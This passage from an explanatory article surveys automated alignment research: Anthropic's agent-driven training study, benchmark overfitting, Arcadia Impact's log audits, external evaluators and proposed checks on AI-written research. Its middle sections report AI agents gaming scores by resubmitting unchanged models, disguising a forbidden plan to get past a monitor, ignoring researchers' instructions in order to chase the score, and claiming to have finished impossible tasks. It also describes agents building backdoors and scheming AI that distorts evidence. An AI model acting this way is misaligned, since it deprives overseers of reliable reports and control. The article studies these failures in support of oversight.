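| Privacy violations | 57% | Another part of a visible benchmark |
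| Seeking power | 41% | New games from a visible benchmark |
| Making unsupported claims | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to users' false beliefs) | 26% | Repeated pressure from the user |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The hidden benchmarks for privacy and power seeking are weaker evidence than the others because they most closely resemble the visible ones.

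The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI invents scenarios and talks to the model. A judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The agents' methods beat the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because the researchers used the hidden benchmark, not Petri, to choose which leading method to audit. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and it may share some blind spots with the Claude agents whose work it was testing.

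Similar benchmark scores can also correspond to very different audit results. For planted instructions, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. For deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way, even though it had closed 82 percent of the gap on the visible benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did about as well in the audit. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether higher benchmark scores stop improving audit results or improve them too little to detect.

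### Side effects and the comparison with people

Anthropic announced that the agents in Chen and colleagues' study had improved the models "without degrading capabilities", but with the best methods, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. General knowledge and arithmetic usually stayed intact. Each fall was small enough to be chance on its own, but if rises and falls were equally likely, ten independent scores would all fall only about once in a thousand times. These scores aren't fully independent, since they use the same prompts and some of the same models, but a real loss is still the more likely explanation.

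The capability check would usually miss a loss of less than about 11 points. The researchers first described general capability as preserved, but the revised paper more accurately describes it as "largely" preserved.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human method both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

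But the people never saw how their methods performed, so they couldn't improve them. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 scores, so it was partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. An agent costs $4 an hour and a person $150, so agents could still be a cheap source of methods for people to refine.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

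In another experiment, agents tried to stop a model from obeying planted instructions, but optimised for only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model slightly worse on the other (−12 percent).

Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a larger scale with disguised harmful requests. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. Two of the benchmarks also rewarded models for refusing more requests of any kind. The highest scores often came from methods that a separate check rejected because they made the model refuse too much. One of these methods left the model answering only 6 percent of harmless requests.

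A team that looked only at its own benchmark would have thought it had solved the problem. Its conclusion would have been grounded in real measurements, but of something narrower than the team intended to measure. Using several benchmarks made this mistake less likely, though all of them could still fail to detect the same kind of misbehaviour.

### Cheating and convergence

After each run, AI monitors searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 percent). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope that chance would raise its score, and one such resubmission reached the top three. Eight had disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewing monitor. The final check used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and the 2.4 percent excludes any cheating that the monitors missed.

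The agents' methods were also very similar. On sycophancy, 98 percent of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on the existing literature. For disguised requests, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents switched approaches when another scored better. Without a score to compare approaches, agents that start from the same literature could easily keep its mistakes.

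Another experiment resembled the plan to use current models to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65 percent in a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. That attempt used only about 2,400 examples, far fewer than published training programmes for other models. But here the agent was trying to raise its audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

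### What the logs revealed at Arcadia Impact

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, examined the records of their own automated projects. In each project, four to six Claude agents submitted a few hundred results, which were scored on a hidden test and ranked on a leaderboard. Partway through, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what its goal was. An AI judge then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched the purpose of the project. When the rating dropped, the researchers knew which part of the log to read.

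In one project, agents had to teach a model combinations of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. Questioning revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another had started optimising directly for the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries to exploit random variation in the scores. A test is no longer held out if agents see their score after every attempt, even if the questions stay secret.

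A project without an objective measure went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence and write an essay arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and an AI judge scored the essay. After about 150 submissions the essay had hardly changed, because the agents had noticed that the judge's scores varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers told them to return to research, but they continued to prioritize the score. One agent began to collect new data after a restart cleared its memory, but went back to trying to raise its score when it lost first place.

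The researchers had also fixed the essay's conclusion in advance, so it would have been ungrounded even if every agent had worked honestly. They admit that fixing it may have encouraged the agents to misbehave.

In the most successful project, agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, and make it survive further training. The test was too easy, and the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. They then built harder tests and found a backdoor that survived those too. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the project. The researchers think the agents pursued the purpose of the task because they could no longer raise their score, but two runs of one task are weak evidence for that explanation. The agents' reports had also become so hard to read that people struggled to check the work.

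An agent can lie when questioned, so its answers are useful mainly for deciding what to look for in the logs. In the concepts project, the researcher might not have checked the logs at all, because nothing in the scores suggested a problem.

### From scores to a safety assessment

Anthropic chose the weak-teacher problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", and the ten alignment failures already had benchmarks. These studies are good evidence that agents can find effective methods once people have chosen what to measure, but little evidence that agents would choose well themselves. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Known answers and separate tests also made errors easier to catch than they would be in most of the hard-to-supervise work that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

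No benchmark can measure whether a model is safe to deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports its assessment of misalignment with eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed. Four kinds of evidence support this claim:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
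- Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it "somewhat unlikely".
- An examination of the training that the models actually received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- Alignment tests of the models make it "unlikely".

None of these is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are of one another. Anthropic lists the limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, the evidence from both earlier models and the new tests could be too favourable. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but this was an internal check because the assessment was about Claude models.

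METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had probably been low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. To the extent that those methods would have missed it, the assessment was ungrounded, even if it was correct. Limited capabilities will become a weaker reason for confidence as models improve.

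Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

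METR had much more access for a separate review in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold can still require judgement, even with extensive internal data.

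In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This summarizes the team's experience and doesn't measure how often such training fails. But like the experiments with single benchmarks, it gives reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations the tests don't cover.

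Catching misconduct may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The monitors in the August study relied partly on written reasoning, and in one case an agent had openly described resubmitting its model as "a lottery". Lindsey's team is now working on monitors that look for unwritten intentions in a model's internal activity.

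## Proposals to make automated research answer to evidence

Anthropic's August study used hidden benchmarks and method papers frozen before any results existed, but both depended on people having already chosen what to measure. Researchers have proposed other safeguards for work that has no benchmark. Most are untested, and agents could satisfy several of them without learning anything from the evidence.

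### Starting with research that people can test

Carlsmith would begin by automating the alignment research that is easiest to check. Some of it aims to improve a measurement, such as how often a model flatters its users. Experiments take more judgement, but new data can expose mistakes. Conceptual research, which resembles philosophy, is the hardest to judge. It includes developing an overall strategy or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. Once AI matches the best human researchers at the testable research, Carlsmith would use it to find better ways of judging conceptual research.

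People can judge research by its content or by the process that produced it. A reader of a string theory textbook can work through the arguments, or check the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent and the suspect seems unable to invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. A coherent paper should likewise be less convincing the more easily its author could have written a coherent false one.

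Carlsmith describes several experiments that automated researchers could run to improve both kinds of judgement. They could have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see which form of debate leads a judge who doesn't know the answer to the truth. They could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reproduce them. They could test forecasting on events that happened after the training data ended, or on events in a simulated civilisation. To study the process, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, which would give evidence about how it would do on problems too hard for anyone to grade.

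That last step can fail without warning. Suppose one agent has learned to find the right answer, and another has learned to give whatever answer human graders will accept. The two behave identically as long as the graders make no mistakes, and diverge only on the hardest problems, where nobody can tell which answer is right. Researchers could distinguish the agents by using graders who do make mistakes, on problems whose answers experts know. Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments like this, with tasks that are hard for non-experts to supervise but easy for experts.

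Nobody has tested Carlsmith's plan as a whole, although the experiments with a weak teacher and a strong student tested one part on a small scale. The plan's most doubtful step is the move from testable to conceptual research. Carlsmith points out that philosophers agree more about which papers are good than about which conclusions are true. An agent trained to meet their standards could therefore write papers that philosophers admire but whose conclusions are wrong. He also accepts that a safety case will always be partly conceptual.

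### Tests with known answers

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several ways to measure whether agents have good research judgement, but leave all of them for future work.

One proposal is to have agents redo finished research. Researchers would collect the notes, code and meeting records of a project whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. An agent would continue the project from some point, and the researchers would compare its progress with that of the original team. They could also have non-experts work with agents, and vary how these teams review their work. Older models have earlier training cutoffs, so more finished projects are available for testing them.

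Testing agents on the records of past research projects would expose an agent that can write a convincing paper but can't tell which experiment to run next. The main weakness is that agents would be scored against the original team's conclusions. If the field shares a mistaken assumption, an agent that makes the same assumption will score well. The records may also reveal the answer, since a team's notes show which ideas it was pursuing. Researchers could reduce both problems by choosing projects whose conclusions were confirmed by later experiments and by including some that reached a dead end.

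Another suggestion is to test how well agents combine evidence by having them predict events that tend to happen together and scoring them on the combinations. Suppose two safety tests are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 4 percent of the time, but if they share a flaw, both might be wrong 15 percent of the time. An agent that judges each test correctly but then multiplies the probabilities would score badly in the second case. Agents can't score well through coherence alone, because the outcomes are real events, but the skill may not transfer. An agent could learn that oil prices and airline shares move together without getting better at noticing that ten papers rely on the same theory.

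To test the reviewers, a "red team" would have an agent hide errors in a body of papers, and a "blue team" would look for them with the help of other agents. Queen and colleagues' auditors have already found most of the errors inserted into single projects with complete records. Errors in a whole literature would be harder to find, because an error might consist only of an assumption that many papers share.

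The share of planted errors that reviewers find can overstate how well they catch genuine ones. Suppose they find 18 of 20 planted errors, along with 9 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 10, and one remains. But genuine errors in AI-written work may be the ones that earlier rounds of review and training failed to remove. If reviewers catch only 30 percent of those, there were about 30, and 21 remain. A poor result on this test is therefore more convincing than a good one. It would also help to have people or a different developer's model plant some of the errors, because an agent may not plant the kinds of errors it makes itself.

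The last suggestion from Bowkis and colleagues, compactification, is to condense a large literature into a few new studies that people have time to check. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, with better predictions earning a higher score. Fewer studies would also mean fewer hidden connections between pieces of evidence.

However, the score measures agreement with the literature, not with the world. A hundred papers that reuse the discarding rule from the battery example would all report that the coating works, and a single new study repeating this claim would let an agent predict their conclusions almost perfectly. A study that described the discarding rule would score equally well and be far more useful to a human reader. Compactification would work better if the new studies had to include fresh measurements. Researchers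 should also check how well the agent predicts the literature's conclusions without reading anything, since it may already have learned them.

### Trying to break a claim

Fa and Culjak, who had two agents reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression, propose that agents spend their effort on refuting claims. Each result would come with the best attempt to refute it, including other explanations and checks that should fail if the result is due to a biased sample or an arbitrary choice. Journals would require an analysis that anyone can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to break its main conclusion. Scientists have always known they should try to refute their results, but doing so took time they could spend on another paper. Agents make this work quick, so scientists have less excuse for skipping it.

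An existing system, POPPER, which Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail and combines the results. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. The system can multiply e-values from successive tests and stop at any point. If it accepts a hypothesis only when the product reaches 20, it will accept a false one by chance at most 5 percent of the time. With one standard conversion, 1/(2√p), p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25 become 5, 2.5 and 1. Their product is 12.5, so the system would have to keep testing before it could accept the hypothesis.

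According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in a fraction of the time. But all its tests reanalyse existing databases. Its 5 percent limit on false positives accounts for chance but not for flaws in the data, which could bias every test in the same direction. Fa and Culjak therefore want agents to design new experiments that can distinguish between explanations, and eventually to run them in automated laboratories.

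An agent could also satisfy the rule by choosing weak tests. A false claim will survive ten independent tests 60 percent of the time if each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. Even if true claims always survive, passing all ten multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by only 1.7, whereas passing a single test that exposes 90 percent of false claims would multiply them by 10. Fa and Culjak suggest that the agent that wrote the analysis should also criticise it, but the agent is likely to overlook its own mistakes. A critic from another developer would be better, particularly if researchers have measured how many known false claims it can expose. Null data and reversed evidence provide such claims.

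### Recording every change of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which aims to make an agent's reasoning possible to check while the work is in progress. The agent records each hypothesis with a prediction that a test could contradict and a probability that the hypothesis is true. It can change this probability only by attaching evidence and explaining the change. It can declare a hypothesis supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and refuted only if it is at most 0.2. Hypotheses that it can't test further become "dormant", with a stated reason. The agent can refine or merge hypotheses only after it has attached evidence to them or reached a verdict, and it can't delete anything from the record.

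The researchers tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a simulator favours and why. The simulator was a machine-learned model of the forces between atoms. In the main comparison, GPT-5.5 worked on one question three times with the protocol and three times with an ordinary planning method. With the planning method, the agent spent 83 percent of its recorded research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, 78 percent of the moves that followed a piece of evidence were belief updates. Much of this difference is expected because only the agent using the protocol had tools for recording beliefs. The comparison did not measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

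The agent did abandon some plausible ideas. After testing, it lowered the probability of one textbook mechanism from 0.50 to 0.14, and that of a refined version from 0.58 to 0.18. For each of the three questions, it proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses and settled all of them. Its final rules, which it rated between 0.90 and 0.97, also predicted the simulator's results for compounds it had not yet examined. Those predictions gave an outside check on its claims about the simulator, but not on claims about real crystals.

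Weaker models used the protocol less well. On the first question, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, compared with 6.7 for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.0 for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4-mini left 36 percent of its hypotheses unsettled. In one run, GPT-4.1 carried out calculations but never connected them to any of its three hypotheses.

The record lets a reader question each step. For example, the agent lowered one hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16 after a single piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, this implies the evidence was nearly three times as probable if the hypothesis was false as if it was true, and a reader can judge whether that is reasonable. But the agent chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence. An agent in the battery example could have recorded the discarding rule, certified the analysis and raised its belief to 0.95 without breaking any rule. Every hypothesis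 that started above 0.7 ended up supported, so the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it favoured rigorously enough. The researchers suggest replacing self-certification with automatic checks or an independent auditor.

### Logs and code

Luo and colleagues found that their auditor was much more accurate when it had the logs and code. They want journals to require these files and audit them, and developers to document every step of a system's work. These measures would mainly expose selective reporting and differences between the paper and the experiment.

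A complete log of one run does not show what happened in other runs. A developer could run a pipeline ten times and submit the paper and log from the most impressive run. Registering each run before it starts, as human researchers preregister their studies, would reveal the other nine. Disclosure also achieves little if nobody reads the files, or if the only reader is another copy of the agent that wrote them.

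### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI companies can't publish all their logs and code, because some of the information would help competitors or criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as a reason for letting outside evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. In October the company gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

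In May, the outside reviewer METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR also found that a staff survey provided little evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. A reviewer who sees only a company's report can catch a weak argument, but not evidence that the report leaves out.

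Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. A model could cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, for example by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

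Anthropic can't veto METR's publications (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). In November it used this right to redact key evidence from METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

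Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's account of it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the UK House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company declined because the redacted material could help other developers. On 4 December he asked instead for a confidential copy by 11 December. Giving a second group of reviewers confidential access would be a useful compromise, since they could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

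OpenAI began a more limited programme in November with four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and use inside the company, and at whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit the reward. That study addresses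 the danger that a company's measurements are accurate but measure the wrong thing.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's new safety programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not kept the promise.

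Other critics doubt that even full access would make evaluators an effective check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which is evidence that it doesn't simply defer to the company. But people who share an office and a professional community can also share assumptions, which might lead even honest evaluators to approve an ungrounded conclusion. Evaluators from different fields, with access guaranteed by law, would answer more of this objection than additional staff from METR.

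### One claim through a series of checks

An invented example shows how several of these measures could work together. Coding agents sometimes claim to have finished impossible tasks. Suppose automated researchers report that a new training method reduces such false claims from 30 percent of impossible tasks to 3 percent, and a company wants to use this result in a safety assessment.

| Check | Before training | After training |
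|---|---|---|
| The agents' own test: false claims | 30% | 3% |
| Null test: false claims by two copies of the untrained model | 30% | 29% |
| New tasks from another team: false claims | 30% | 9% |
| Search by a rival developer's agent: false claims or misleading omissions | 35% | 24% |
| Records of real work: false claims or misleading omissions | 33% | 22% |

In the null test, reviewers label one of two copies of the untrained model "trained" and rerun the original analysis. It shows almost no difference between them, so the label alone doesn't raise a model's score. If the analysis had shown a large improvement, the reviewers wouldn't have needed further tests.

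Another team then writes new tasks without seeing the method. On these tasks, the rate of false claims still falls, but to 9 percent instead of 3. Part of the original improvement was therefore specific to the agents' own test.

For the next check, an agent from another developer earns a reward for finding misleading reports of any kind. It discovers that the trained model often describes what it did without mentioning what it couldn't do. These omissions have risen from 5 to 15 percent of tasks, which cancels about half of the improvement. Reruns would not have revealed this, because the original researchers had counted only false statements.

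Finally, embedded evaluators examine company records of 1,000 impossible tasks from before the change and 1,000 from after it. Employees learned only later that these tasks were impossible, so the model had no obvious sign of a test. Misleading reports fell by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The company can now say that the method reduces misleading reports by about a third in this kind of work, far less than the original 90 percent. This conclusion is grounded because each check could have changed it, but it doesn't show how a much more capable model would behave after the same training.

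### When the decisive experiment is too dangerous

Even with these measures, the direct test of a superhuman system is still to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues write that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and that the methods may stop working beyond that level.

Running more safe tests helps only up to a point. If 30,000 independent tests produce no failures, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate in such tests is below 1 in 10,000. They learn much less about situations unlike the tests, and almost nothing about a scheming system that recognises when it is being tested.

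Carlsmith's main reply is that people could first build AI researchers about as good as the best human ones, whose work is much easier to judge than a superintelligence's. Those researchers could then prepare for the step to superintelligence far faster than people could. He thinks that building them may not require any major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. The step to superintelligence would still be untestable, but it would come later and after much more preparation. Carlsmith accepts that human-level research may not be enough, however much of it is done.

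Researchers can also gather evidence about the next system before anyone deploys it, by studying how behaviour changes as models become more capable and by examining a model's internal activity without giving it any power. But Carlsmith warns that a scheming AI could distort the evidence from its behaviour, and perhaps also the evidence from its internal activity if it learned to control that activity. These methods therefore depend on first detecting or preventing scheming, which is part of what they are supposed to help with.

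Safe experiments are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Even many good results would still leave doubts about untested situations, but if a weaker model tried to sabotage its successor's training, developers would have a strong reason not to build the successor in the same way. Carlsmith considers such evidence of danger valuable even if automated research never finds a solution. The evidence helps only if developers are willing to stop when they see it.

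The checks also require time, computing power and skilled labour. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent research to train on and few experts to give feedback. Commercial pressure may help, because companies in biology and other fields also need ways to judge AI-written research. But a failed drug experiment usually does less harm than a mistaken safety assessment, and the tools may arrive only after AI systems have become much more dangerous. Carlsmith says he has no sophisticated answer to these practical problems. In his view, developers have to do the work and slow the growth of AI capabilities enough to leave time for it. A long global pause, or a way to enhance human researchers, could reduce the need for automated alignment research, but he thinks relying on either would be unwise.
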